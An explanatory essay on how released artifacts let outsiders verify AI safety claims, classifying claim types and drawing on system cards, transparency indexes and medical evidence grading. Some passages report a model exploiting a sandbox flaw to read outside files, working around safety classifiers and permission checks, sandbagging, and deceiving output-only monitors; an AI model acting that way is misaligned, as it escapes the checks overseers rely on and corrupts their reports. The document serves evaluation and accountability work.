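# What Released Artifacts Can and Cannot Show About AI Safety Claims

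## Safety claims, released artifacts and what it means to check one with the other

A safety claim is a public statement about how dangerous, controllable or well protected an AI system is, which someone gives as a reason to trust, release, restrict or fear the system. Developers make such claims in the reports that accompany new models, and researchers, government institutes and critics make them too. Outsiders rarely see the work behind a claim, only what its author has released, which may be a score, test questions, records of test runs, code or the model itself. These released materials, called artifacts, determine how far anyone else can check the claim.

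Published safety claims are often close to "the model refuses 99% of harmful requests". In July 2026, for example, Anthropic wrote that its model Claude Opus 5 "maintained high harmless response rates on single-turn harmful requests", meaning requests made in one message. To check the 99% figure, a reader would first need the requests, since a model can refuse a blunt demand for a bomb recipe and still answer a disguised one. The reader would also need to know what counted as a refusal, since an answer may decline and then supply half the information anyway. Finally, the reader would need to know who or what counted the refusals, which version of the model was tested, and what other safeguards were running at the time.

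*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) discusses nearly the same example, a model that refuses 94% of the harmful prompts in a test called HarmBench. It lists four necessary items: the prompt set, the judging protocol, the scoring rubric and an identifier for the model version.

Even "the model" can be ambiguous. In June 2026, outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 found that it passed some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores, one that included the older model's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. On another test, Agents' Last Exam, the switch appeared only as a separate event in the log, so someone reading only the responses could have credited Fable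 5 with Opus 4.8's work. Those tests measured ability, but refusal rates have the same problem. If one model declines a request and another answers it, the request counts as refused in a claim about the first model but as answered in a claim about the whole service.

### How one evaluation produces the artifacts

An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Inspect, the testing software of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), shows the usual steps. According to its documentation, the tester starts with a dataset in which each row pairs an input with a target, the answer the tester is looking for. The software sends each input to the model and collects the response. If the responses are free text, a second model grades each one against its target. The software records the messages and events of every run in a log file. The tester can also set in code how the software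 retries failed runs and how many messages, tokens (fragments of words) or seconds a run may use before it must stop.

Suppose a developer tests whether a model refuses harmful requests by giving it 1,000 of them. These requests are the prompts. The rubric is the set of rules for telling a refusal from a harmful answer, and the judge is the person, program or model that applies it. Each run produces a transcript, also called a log, which contains the input, the output, any tool use and, if the developer discloses it, the model's written reasoning. The code includes the program that runs the test and the scaffold, which is the software that gives the model tools, instructions and repeated turns. If the judge marks 990 responses as refusals, the score is 99%.

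An evaluation starts with the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has them can run the model, alter it and look inside it. Developers save many versions during training, called checkpoints, and the evaluation may use a different checkpoint from the one the public later uses.

Reducing the transcripts to a score discards information. Anyone with the 1,000 transcripts and the judge's verdicts can calculate the score, but the score alone isn't enough to reconstruct the transcripts. A developer who publishes only the 99% score therefore gives outsiders the least informative part of the evaluation.

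### Five grades of checking

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines verification as the ability of developers or third parties to verify claims about an AI system's development, behavior, capabilities and safety. It treats access separately, defining it as the ability to interact with a system and obtain data about it. The distinction is useful because a person may have full use of a model and still lack the prompts its developer used to produce the 99% figure. Verification also comes in degrees, and five grades are enough to describe them.

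A claim is *stated only* when the reader has just the figure and the name of its publisher. Professional assessors are often in this position. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which a panel of experts graded nine AI companies, draws mainly on public documents and a company survey. Its compilers acknowledge that they "cannot independently verify individual company claims and must assume official reports are truthful".

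A claim is *inspected* when the reader can examine some of the material behind it, such as the rubric and fifty of the prompts. The reader might find that most of the "harmful requests" were rude jokes, or that the rubric treats any response containing an apology as a refusal, but cannot tell from inspection whether the judge counted correctly.

A claim can be *recomputed from released data* only if the developer publishes all 1,000 transcripts. An outsider can then recount, apply a stricter rubric or use a different judge, and see whether the 99% figure holds. The outsider still has to trust that the transcripts are genuine and that none are missing.

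A *rerun* removes that dependence. It requires the prompts, the code, the rubric and a way to query the same checkpoint, but not necessarily the weights. The outsider sends the 1,000 requests again and collects new responses. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a second run might give 98.7% even if nothing is wrong. A rerun still uses the requests the developer chose, so any bias in that choice remains.

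The highest grade is for claims *tested under conditions the developer did not choose*. The outsider writes new requests, translates them, spreads one request over several messages, or puts more effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. If the model refuses 99% of the developer's requests but 70% of the outsider's, the 99% figure is correct for the developer's test set but a poor guide to how the model handles other requests.

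A claim does not have to pass through the grades in order. Anyone with an account can test a public chatbot with their own harmful requests, and the Future of Life Institute relies partly on safety benchmarks that Stanford University and others maintain. An outsider may learn a good deal about the model from such a test, while the developer's own 99% remains stated only because nobody outside has seen the requests that produced it. Grades therefore apply to individual claims, and one release can contain claims at all five grades.

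Open weights alone are not enough to verify a safety claim either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. An outsider can use the weights to rerun a published refusal test, but it is hard to tell without knowing the training data whether the model was trained on the same requests and learned to refuse those in particular.

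### Checkability and truth

A grade describes what an outsider can do to check a claim, and the system may be safe or unsafe at any grade. A developer might run a careful test, get an honest 99% and publish only the number, in which case the claim is true but no outsider can confirm it. Another developer might claim 99% and release every transcript, and an outsider who recounts them might find 93% and show that the claim is false. A low grade means that believing the claim requires trusting whoever made it. It isn't evidence that the claim is false, especially since there can be good reasons to withhold artifacts. For example, a list of requests that get a model to give weapons instructions is itself dangerous.

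An artifact may also be enough to refute a claim but not to confirm it. Suppose the developer releases 200 of the 1,000 transcripts. A refusal rate of 99% allows at most ten harmful answers. If an outsider finds fifteen among the 200, the rate can be no higher than 98.5%, so the claim is false whatever the other 800 contain. If the outsider finds none, the true rate could still be anywhere from 20% to 100%, since all 800 unseen responses might be harmful. A random sample would narrow that range a great deal, if the outsider could tell that it was random. Whether a claim is easier to refute or to confirm depends on the type of claim. For example, one genuine transcript can confirm that a model has given a harmful answer, although no number of refusals can prove that it never will.

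### How much developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic count of what companies disclose about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which products are built. It scores each company on 100 yes-or-no questions, covering topics from the sources of its training data to its whistleblower policy, and gives one point for each adequate disclosure. Two researchers independently scored each of 13 companies on every question and agreed 89.4% of the time; the companies then had a chance to respond. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, with IBM at 95 and xAI and Midjourney at 14 each. The scores measure disclosure, so IBM's 95 does not show that its models are safe.

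A few of the questions are directly about safety claims. They cover whether a company published test results and whether it also released the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the tests.

| What the company tested | Companies that published results (of 13) | Companies that released code and prompts for a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 12 | 2 |
| Risks, before release | 4 | 1 |
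| Effect of safeguards added in training | 3 | 0 |

The opening claim about refusals would fall in one of the two lower rows. IBM was the only company whose risk tests an outsider could repeat. No company adequately disclosed train-test overlap, which is how much of its capability tests appeared in its training data.

The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023, but the fall in 2025 is an imperfect measure of growing secrecy because Wan and colleagues carried over only 9 of the 100 questions unchanged, wrote 55 new ones, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time. Even so, seven of the nine companies scored in both 2024 and 2025 lost points. The share of companies that agreed to submit a report also fell from 74% to 30%, according to the project's public summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

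That edition, the latest, covers flagship models as of May 2025. Newer assessments use different criteria. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, scored 39 models on 21 documentation questions drawn from the European Union's AI Act, and the mean score was 64%. Because it asks different questions and scores models instead of companies, this result cannot show that disclosure has improved since the Index. The Future of Life Institute, using evidence up to June 2026, found that almost no company obtains genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations.

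### Whether the weightiest claims are the hardest to check

Vishwarupe and colleagues, computer scientists at Oxford, argue that this lack of evidence is part of a pattern they call the "evidential inversion". In most of machine learning, they say, the expectation that others can repeat a result grows with its consequences, but for the safety of the most advanced models the reverse is often true. Their ranking starts with ordinary image-recognition results, which come with code, weights and a fixed test set. Next are capability benchmarks, often with public prompts, and then safety scores such as a HarmBench pass rate, which are typically reported as a summary statistic. Below these are reports by red teams (testers who play the attacker) on whether a model helps people make weapons, which give a prose account but no protocol. Last are overall judgements that a model poses little risk to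 society, for which they find "no traceable methodology".

The evidence for this ranking is mixed. The ratings are judgements rather than counts from a sample of claims. The ranking draws on the Transparency Index, but its figure for the Index's latest fall is 9 points, for a weighted average of flagship developers, while the Index itself reports 17. The Index does support part of the argument. Companies are clearly less willing to publish results on risks and safeguards than on capabilities, with twelve publishing on capabilities, four on risks and three on safeguards. Among those that published, two of the twelve made a rerun possible for capabilities, one of the four for risks and none of the three for safeguards. These numbers are too small to show a steady decline.

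They also cite research on the quality of the tests. One group found that comparisons of attack success rates often rest on measurements of low validity. Another showed that models can give deceptive answers that fool every monitor relying on outputs alone. These findings are good reasons to want the artifacts behind a safety score, but they do not establish that more consequential results are less reproducible. The HarmBench example counts against that claim, since its prompts are public and an outsider can run them on any model that is open to queries.

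The case study by Vishwarupe and colleagues is more persuasive. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it published a technical report and a risk assessment, and UK AISI and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute ran their own evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues regard this as the most cooperative disclosure observable at the time. Even so, key sections of the risk assessment were redacted, the capability evaluations relied substantially on internal methods, and third parties could not reproduce the safety claims.

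Secrecy is only part of the reason that safety claims are hard to check. When Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, it said it now assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior as "low rather than very low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. An outsider could not reproduce that assessment by running a set of prompts, because it is a judgement drawn from many results. A reader with every artifact could repeat the individual tests and still disagree about the word "low". The ranking by Vishwarupe and colleagues puts such judgements on the same scale as test scores, so it does not distinguish claims that are hard to check because a developer withheld the evidence from claims that no release could make fully repeatable.

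## Writing the claim down so that it can be checked

A refusal rate and a judgement that risk is "low" need different evidence, but safety reports often don't separate them. The first step in checking a report is therefore to rewrite its sentences as separate claims, each specific enough that a reader can say what would prove it wrong. Most claims that developers and their critics publish fall into six types. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the report that accompanied Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, contains examples of all six. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.

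### Six types of claim

An existence claim is a claim that something happened at least once. For example, Anthropic reports that an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment for the test, and read files outside it. One genuine log is enough to establish this. To refute it, a critic would have to show that the log was false, misread or from another model, because failing to reproduce the behavior would not show that it never happened.

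A rate claim is about how often something happens under stated conditions. Anthropic says that Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored inside the company. Finding a rate of 0.01% or more in the same responses would refute this. A single log is not enough to check the claim, because someone has to examine all the responses, or a random sample of them, with a reliable way of recognizing the behavior. If the monitor misses half the cases, the true rate is twice the measured one.

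A comparison claim needs two results obtained in the same way. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, give an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a virology troubleshooting test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer. SecureBio, which developed the test, later ran its recommended, harder version, in which the model must find every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the finding of no difference held only for the easier version.

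A causal claim is about why a behavior occurs or what a safeguard changed. According to Anthropic, safety instructions in the system prompt (the standing text a service gives a model before the user's first message) improved how Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests on the company's chat site. A tester would check this by sending the same requests to the same checkpoint with and without the instructions, keeping everything else fixed. If the results matched, the claim would be false for those requests.

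An absence claim is a claim that a system lacks some ability, aim or behavior. One counterexample refutes it, but confirming it would require ruling out counterexamples under every untried prompt and scaffold. Developers often make a narrower claim. Anthropic writes that its monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance. This is a rate claim, with zero detected cases, and it would still be true if the model had sandbagged undetected. A reader who shortens it to "the model does not sandbag" turns it into an absence claim, which the monitoring cannot support.

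Finally, an adequacy claim is a claim that risk is low enough, or safeguards good enough, for a decision such as release. Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, but believes its protections make the catastrophic risk "low, but still not negligible". A critic could refute this risk assessment by finding a practical way around the protections or a route to harm that Anthropic overlooked. Even a critic who accepts all the facts could still think the remaining risk is too high.

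Each type of claim on the list usually needs most of the evidence the previous one needs, plus something more. A rate requires many observations instead of one, a comparison requires two rates, and a causal claim requires a comparison in which only one thing varies. An absence claim extends to conditions nobody tested, and an adequacy claim typically combines several of the other types with a view about acceptable risk. The order is only approximate, since testing the effect of one system prompt can be easier than measuring the rate of a very rare behavior. It describes the burden of evidence on the person making the claim, not on a critic.

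Developers can change the type of claim they rely on as models improve. In March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* described the company's first general-purpose model with protections for "High" capability in cybersecurity. When a developer relies on such protections, a critic has to show that they fail, because showing that the underlying model has dangerous hacking skills no longer refutes the safety claim.

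### From a score to a conclusion

Vishwarupe and colleagues distinguish descriptive claims, which report a result, from normative claims, which say that a model is safe enough or adequately protected. In research papers, they treat a claim as normative if it is used in the abstract, conclusion or policy discussion to support a release decision or to argue that a threshold has been crossed or a safeguard is adequate. A 99% refusal rate in a table of results is therefore descriptive, but it becomes part of a normative claim when the developer cites it as a reason to release the model.

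Drawing the conclusion from the result requires a threshold and a threat model, which is an account of who might cause harm, by what steps, and what now stops them. Musheno's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (Center for Strategic and International Studies) describes a threshold as a gate beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. A score can be called dangerously high only in relation to such an actor and harm.

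For example, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on a version of the virology test, and human experts averaged 0.221. This is good evidence that the model answers such questions better than experts. It shows that the model could help a novice make a weapon only if a lack of such answers is part of what holds novices back. If the real obstacle is obtaining materials or working with them by hand, the score means much less. The threat model consists of claims about the world that more virology questions would not test.

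A reviewer can also reject the step from evidence to conclusion without showing that the conclusion is false. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 report that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research and development. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument with access to some non-public material. It judged in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

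### Claim inventories and scope statements

Vishwarupe and colleagues want NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, to require a claim inventory from anyone who submits a paper with safety claims about advanced models. Submitters would list every such claim with its scope, the artifacts needed to evaluate it and the main uncertainties. They would also say whether the public, only confidential reviewers or no outsiders could see those artifacts. The proposal lists five common kinds of claim and the artifacts needed to evaluate each. The last column of the table below assigns these five kinds to the six types.

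| Example claim | Artifacts needed, according to Vishwarupe and colleagues | Type |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts in HarmBench | Prompts, judging protocol, model version, rubric | Rate |
| Training on human feedback cut toxic outputs by 80% from the base model | Training configuration, reward model (which scored outputs during training), evaluation pipeline, base checkpoint | Causal |
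| Outside testers found no help with weapons of mass destruction above a threshold | Test protocol, threshold and the reasons for it, scope of the test set | Absence |
| Training on written principles produces refusals on 99% of jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat safeguards) | Jailbreaks, the principles, rubric, checkpoint | Rate and causal |
| The model poses low risk to critical infrastructure | Evaluation scope, methodology, raters' qualifications, scoring criteria | Adequacy |

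Sorting the examples by type reveals two gaps in the lists. The artifacts for the jailbreak claim would let an outsider check the 99% figure, but not whether training on written principles produced it. Checking that would require a comparison model without that training. The list for the infrastructure claim has no threshold for "low" and no threat model.

Each claim has a scope statement with four parts. The first identifies the system tested, such as a training checkpoint, a version with its refusals relaxed or the finished product. The second describes the test environment, such as whether it was offline or live. The third lists the components present, including elicitation, scoring, monitoring and human review. The fourth states the uncertainties, such as the judge's error rate or the chance that the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test.

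Vishwarupe and colleagues fill in an inventory for an invented paper whose title states that refusal training reduced a model's ability to help with weapons to below a critical threshold. According to the scope statement, the test used a checkpoint with its refusals relaxed and its other safeguards off. That setup is sensible for finding a dangerous ability, but it is a poor test of what refusal training achieved. One inventory entry also says mistakenly that the training "reduces refusal-rate" from 71% to 94%, which is an increase. A reader can catch the error only because the entry gives both figures.

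Some developers and reviewers already do part of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, some with numbered sub-claims, so a critic can say exactly which step is wrong. It also lists limitations. Claim 1 is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and the first limitation is that they might have stronger ones than the company believes.

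Reviews need scope statements too. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by saying that they relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and that their review is "relatively lightweight". Readers can therefore tell that the reviewers assessed an argument and did not rerun the tests behind it. The reviewers also say that Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions.

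### What would change the developer's conclusion

A claim with a clear type and scope may still lack a threshold. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (June 2025), Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models' capabilities were not too dangerous. The review found that the companies seldom explained why their results implied safety or what results would have changed their minds.

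OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but did not explain why it judged that o3, which matched or beat human experts on several tests, could not yet do so. Google DeepMind gave results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human performance. Anthropic published thresholds for many tests, but mostly did not say what they meant or which ones its conclusion depended on. Stein-Perlman found Google DeepMind's cybersecurity scores low enough to suggest safety, though the company had not said what score would be too high.

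Reed and colleagues reached a similar result with a more systematic method. They checked the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro against the 28 items that *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists for reporting chemical and biological tests. One item asks whether the developer states conditions that would falsify its conclusion, and none of the three reports gave concrete ones. Google DeepMind's results also lacked human scores for comparison. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. Since both reviews cover the same companies in the same months, their agreement is good evidence about those reports but weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

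Developers have reasons for not publishing a simple pass mark. Reed and colleagues note that OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance for internal use, and accept that a developer may prefer to weigh all the evidence together while the science of evaluation is still young. They ask only that developers publish beforehand an example of results that would signal much higher risk, which the developers could later revise. Anthropic has moved further toward overall judgement. The policy it adopted in February puts less emphasis on pass-or-fail thresholds, according to *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In September, Anthropic argued that automated biology tests are necessary but not sufficient, because short tests may miss general improvements that make research more productive.

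Reports from 2026 do better in at least one area. Anthropic has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes it as requiring that progress be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and that the cause plausibly be AI doing the research, not more computing power or other inputs. In its September card, Anthropic said it did not observe a sustained doubling attributable to AI.

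The definition gave outsiders something specific to dispute. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research about 1.9 times, and perhaps up to 3 times. It rejects the company's decision that its November model had not crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on that assessment, also concludes that Anthropic has crossed it, and quotes a securities filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The public still cannot recalculate the speedup, because Anthropic redacted many of the underlying measures.

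Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons is much less definite. In June, the company called its judgement that Mythos 5 fell below that threshold "much less clear" than for earlier models. Mowshowitz agreed in November that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed it, but asked what higher number would have changed the decision. There is less evidence about other developers. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest results and that OpenAI's and Google's cards had similar limits. This finding about reproducibility does not show whether those two companies now say what would change their conclusions.

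### Splitting up a paragraph from a system card

One conclusion can contain several claims. The September card's paragraph on new biological weapons contains four stated claims and one implied claim. A model crosses the CB-2 threshold if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the few world-leading specialists otherwise needed to develop and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic says Mythos 5.1 is modestly more capable than earlier models but has weaknesses that keep it below the threshold, and that the model will have expanded safeguards anyway.

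| Claim | Type | Scope of the evidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 is modestly more capable than Mythos 5 and Opus 5 | Comparison | Automated tests, and ratings by experts | Equal or worse results under the same conditions |
| It has weak ideas, poor judgement and poor calibration, and makes errors that take expertise to catch | Rate, with no figure | Sessions with experts and non-experts, generally on an earlier version without safeguards | Sessions in which the final version seldom shows these faults |
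| These weaknesses prevent it from replacing scarce specialists | Causal | The same sessions and a planning exercise | A team that succeeds with the model despite the weaknesses |
| It does not cross CB-2 | Absence | All of the above | One demonstration that the model can fill the specialist's role |
| The expanded safeguards are sufficient (implied) | Adequacy | None given in the paragraph | A practical way around the safeguards |

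Even the version tested is unclear at first. Anthropic says in its summary that all these evaluations used the final version of Mythos 5.1, but explains two pages later that several scores came from an earlier version without safeguards, because refusals would have lowered the results. The automated CB-2 tests used the final version, while participants in the expert sessions generally used the earlier one. Anthropic suspects that the model's weaknesses were somewhat worse in the earlier version and says this modestly reduces its confidence. The difference matters because the argument that the model remains below CB-2 depends on those weaknesses.

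The planning exercise is relevant to the causal claim. Five teams, each pairing a biologist with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan a defense against an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Graders could not reliably tell their teams' plans from the others, and the best non-specialist team outscored one specialist team on every measure. This suggests that the model can make up for much of a gap in expertise despite its weaknesses. It does not refute the claim, because the task was defensive and the specialists were not necessarily among the few world-leading experts the threshold refers to.

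The absence claim has no numerical threshold. Mythos 5.1 exceeded Anthropic's benchmarks of "notable capability" on both automated CB-2 tests. On one, which involved designing RNA sequences, it beat the 75th percentile of human participants. Anthropic regards these tests as early indicators, so the high scores do not overturn its conclusion, though low scores would have supported it. The decision therefore depends mainly on expert judgement. The top score on the experts' scale, 4, means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. Anthropic reports that no expert has yet given a model that score, but does not say how many such scores would change its conclusion.

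## How medicine and forensic science grade evidence

Anthropic based its conclusion that Mythos 5.1 remains below the CB-2 threshold on automated tests, expert ratings and a planning exercise, but gave no rule for combining them. Doctors and courts have dealt with the same problem for longer, because they too must act on technical claims they can't check themselves, often when the party making the claim holds most of the evidence. Medicine has a standard procedure for rating confidence in a body of evidence, and researchers have measured what readers miss when they see only the published results. Forensic science is less settled, but some of its disputes are closer to those about AI because they concern software.

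### How GRADE rates certainty

Many medical reviewers use a system called GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation). They collect the studies on a question, such as whether a drug shortens hospital stays, and estimate the size of the effect. They then rate their certainty in that estimate as high, moderate, low or very low. Low certainty means the true effect may differ substantially from the estimate.

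The starting level depends on the study's design. In *Core GRADE 4* (2025), Guyatt, Wang and colleagues explain that randomized trials start at high certainty. Chance decides who gets the treatment in these trials, so the groups should differ in little else. Other studies of treatments start at low certainty, because the patients who got the treatment may have been healthier or sicker than the others to begin with, and statistical adjustment cannot remove every such difference.

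Reviewers then consider the five reasons for lowering the rating that Balshem, Helfand and colleagues set out in an earlier GRADE guideline. The table pairs each reason with a similar problem in testing whether an AI model refuses harmful requests.

| Reason to lower certainty | Meaning in medicine | Similar problem in a refusal test |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in a study's design or conduct may push its result in one direction | The judge counts partly harmful answers as refusals |
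| Imprecision | Too few patients to rule out chance | The test has only 50 requests |
| Inconsistency | Studies disagree and nobody can explain why | The model refuses 99% of one set of requests and 80% of a similar set |
| Indirectness | The patients, treatment, comparison or outcome differ from those in the question | The requests are all in English, but the claim covers all users |
| Publication bias | Studies with unwelcome results stay unpublished | The developer reports only the tests that went well |

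A body of evidence can keep its rating even if some of the studies are flawed. Reviewers sort the studies into those at low and high risk of bias and compare the results. Guyatt and colleagues describe a review of steroids for patients in hospital with pneumonia. Steroids shortened the stay by an average of 4.41 days in six trials at high risk of bias (359 patients) and by 1.00 day in three trials at low risk (1,288 patients). The reviewers used only the trials at low risk and did not lower the certainty rating. If the two groups had agreed, the reviewers would have combined all nine trials, since agreement suggests that the flaws had little effect on the results.

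Reviewers can also raise the rating of well-conducted studies without randomization. They consider raising it one level if a treatment or exposure at least doubles or halves a risk, or two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold, because hidden differences between patients seldom produce effects that large. For example, babies who slept on their fronts had 4.46 times the odds of sudden infant death of those who slept on their backs, enough to raise the rating one level. Reviewers may also raise it when a larger dose goes with a larger effect, though this can mislead. Studies once found more pancreatic cancer among people who drank more coffee, but smoking was the cause, and heavier smokers drank more coffee. *Non-randomised evaluations of strategies to increase participant retention in randomised controlled trials* lists a third reason, from older versions of GRADE. Reviewers may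 raise the rating when all the plausible biases would strengthen their confidence in the effect, as when a treatment does better even though sicker patients received it.

A GRADE rating applies to the answer to a particular question, so one study can contribute to several different ratings. Suppose that everyone in a drug trial knows which patients got the drug. This could easily influence how patients describe their pain, but it could hardly influence whether an assessor records them as dead. The trial could therefore support high certainty about deaths and lower certainty about pain. When reviewers need a single rating across outcomes, they usually take the lowest among those critical to the decision, according to BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?*

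Even for one outcome, the rating depends on the exact claim. Under *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), reviewers therefore choose the target of the rating before they assess imprecision. If trials show that a drug shortens an illness by somewhere between 2 and 30 hours, reviewers can be confident that it helps but unsure that it helps enough to matter. GRADE also separates the rating from any recommendation. A doctor may reasonably advise against a treatment that certainly works if it is expensive or unpleasant. An adequacy claim about an AI system also involves this kind of judgement beyond rating the evidence.

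### The objection to ranking study designs

Some philosophers of medicine argue that GRADE is still a hierarchy of study designs, even though reviewers can adjust the ratings afterwards. They say it undervalues knowledge of how a treatment works in the body and favors well-designed trials over relevant ones. A randomized trial can give an excellent estimate of a drug's effect on healthy 30-year-olds but be a poor guide to treating frail 80-year-olds.

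GRADE handles relevance fairly well, because reviewers can lower the rating of such a trial for indirectness. The starting levels are also less rigid than critics suggest. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, an internal examination of the bowel. Per 1,000 people, it found bleeding in 1.64 and perforation in 0.85. The study had no comparison group, which would normally mean very low certainty. But people who haven't had a colonoscopy almost never suffer these injuries in a given month, so Guyatt and colleagues regard the figures as high-certainty evidence. They also accept adrenaline for severe allergic reactions without a formal study, because patients did so badly before it and so much better with it. Some reviewers have dropped the different starting levels. *Comparative Effectiveness of Amiodarone Versus Lidocaine as Antiarrhythmic Therapy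 for Cardiac Arrest*, a 2026 review, started every design at high certainty and then lowered the rating where hidden differences between patients were likely.

GRADE handles mechanism less well. The colonoscopy and adrenaline examples both depend on knowing what happens to people without the procedure or drug, and reviewers need biology to judge whether an effect in young adults will carry over to old ones. GRADE leaves room for this knowledge but has no separate step for assessing it. Lacking such a step would be a serious gap in a system for rating AI evidence, because nobody yet understands the mechanisms inside large models well enough to say in general which test results will carry over to new conditions.

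### What each layer of trial documents shows

GRADE ratings can only be as good as the evidence reviewers can see. The results of a drug trial are recorded at several levels of detail. A journal article summarizes the trial in a few pages, and a public registry may hold a separate summary. The manufacturer also writes a clinical study report for regulators, with the full methods and results. In a sample of 78 such reports, the typical one had about 450 pages of text and main tables and another 550 pages of detailed listings. The individual patient data are more detailed still, and record each person's measurements.

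The flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) is the best-known case in which reviewers moved from journal articles to full trial reports. Public health agencies recommended the drug and stockpiled it for pandemics. Support for its wider benefits came partly from drug company analyses, including one from 2003 by Kaiser and colleagues. *The Value of Neuraminidase Inhibitors*, a survey of reviews of such drugs, describes these analyses as limited in quality and partly based on unpublished material that had not been peer reviewed. Because of flaws in the 2003 analysis, a team from Cochrane, an international organization that reviews medical evidence, decided to rely on the full trial reports instead of journal articles.

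The team had to negotiate with Roche, the manufacturer, and at first obtained only parts of the unpublished reports. Its 2014 review, Jefferson, Jones and colleagues' *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children*, aimed to cover every randomized trial, published or not, that compared oseltamivir or a similar drug with a placebo. The reviewers searched registries and regulators' archives and asked the manufacturers for study reports. They found that oseltamivir shortened symptoms by less than a day. They concluded that the trials could not show whether it reduced complications such as pneumonia, because the trial researchers had not used proper diagnostic definitions. Someone who read a summary giving only the number of pneumonia cases couldn't have known this.

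The study reports did not end the argument. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* describes a later Roche-funded analysis that also found the drug shortened symptoms by about a day. The two groups mostly disagreed about which patients to count. The Cochrane team counted everyone who entered the trials with flu-like symptoms, and concluded that the drug had no specific effect on the virus. The Roche-funded team also looked separately at patients with laboratory-confirmed flu, and found a benefit in them but none in patients who turned out not to have flu. A drug that acts on the virus would be expected to produce this pattern, so the Cochrane conclusion looks too strong on this point. It remained uncertain whether the drug prevents complications. In 2023, *Evaluation of Oseltamivir Used to Prevent Hospitalization in Outpatients With Influenza* still described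 no outpatient flu treatment as proven to keep people out of hospital.

Oseltamivir could have been an unusual case, so we also need to know how much trial information is normally missing. Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues (2013), in *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, measured this for 101 drug trials with nearly 70,000 patients. Most of the authors worked at the German institute that assesses drugs for the public health system, which had obtained the full study reports from manufacturers. They listed 1,080 outcomes that matter to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects, and checked whether the study report, the journal article or the registry gave enough data on each for another researcher to use in a combined analysis.

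| Type of outcome | Number | Complete in study reports | Complete in public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 1,080 | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths | 92 | 100% | 53% |
| Symptoms | 215 | 78% | 30% |
| Quality of life | 30 | 57% | 20% |
| Serious adverse events | 101 | 88% | 51% |
| Side effects of special concern for the condition | 321 | 84% | 27% |

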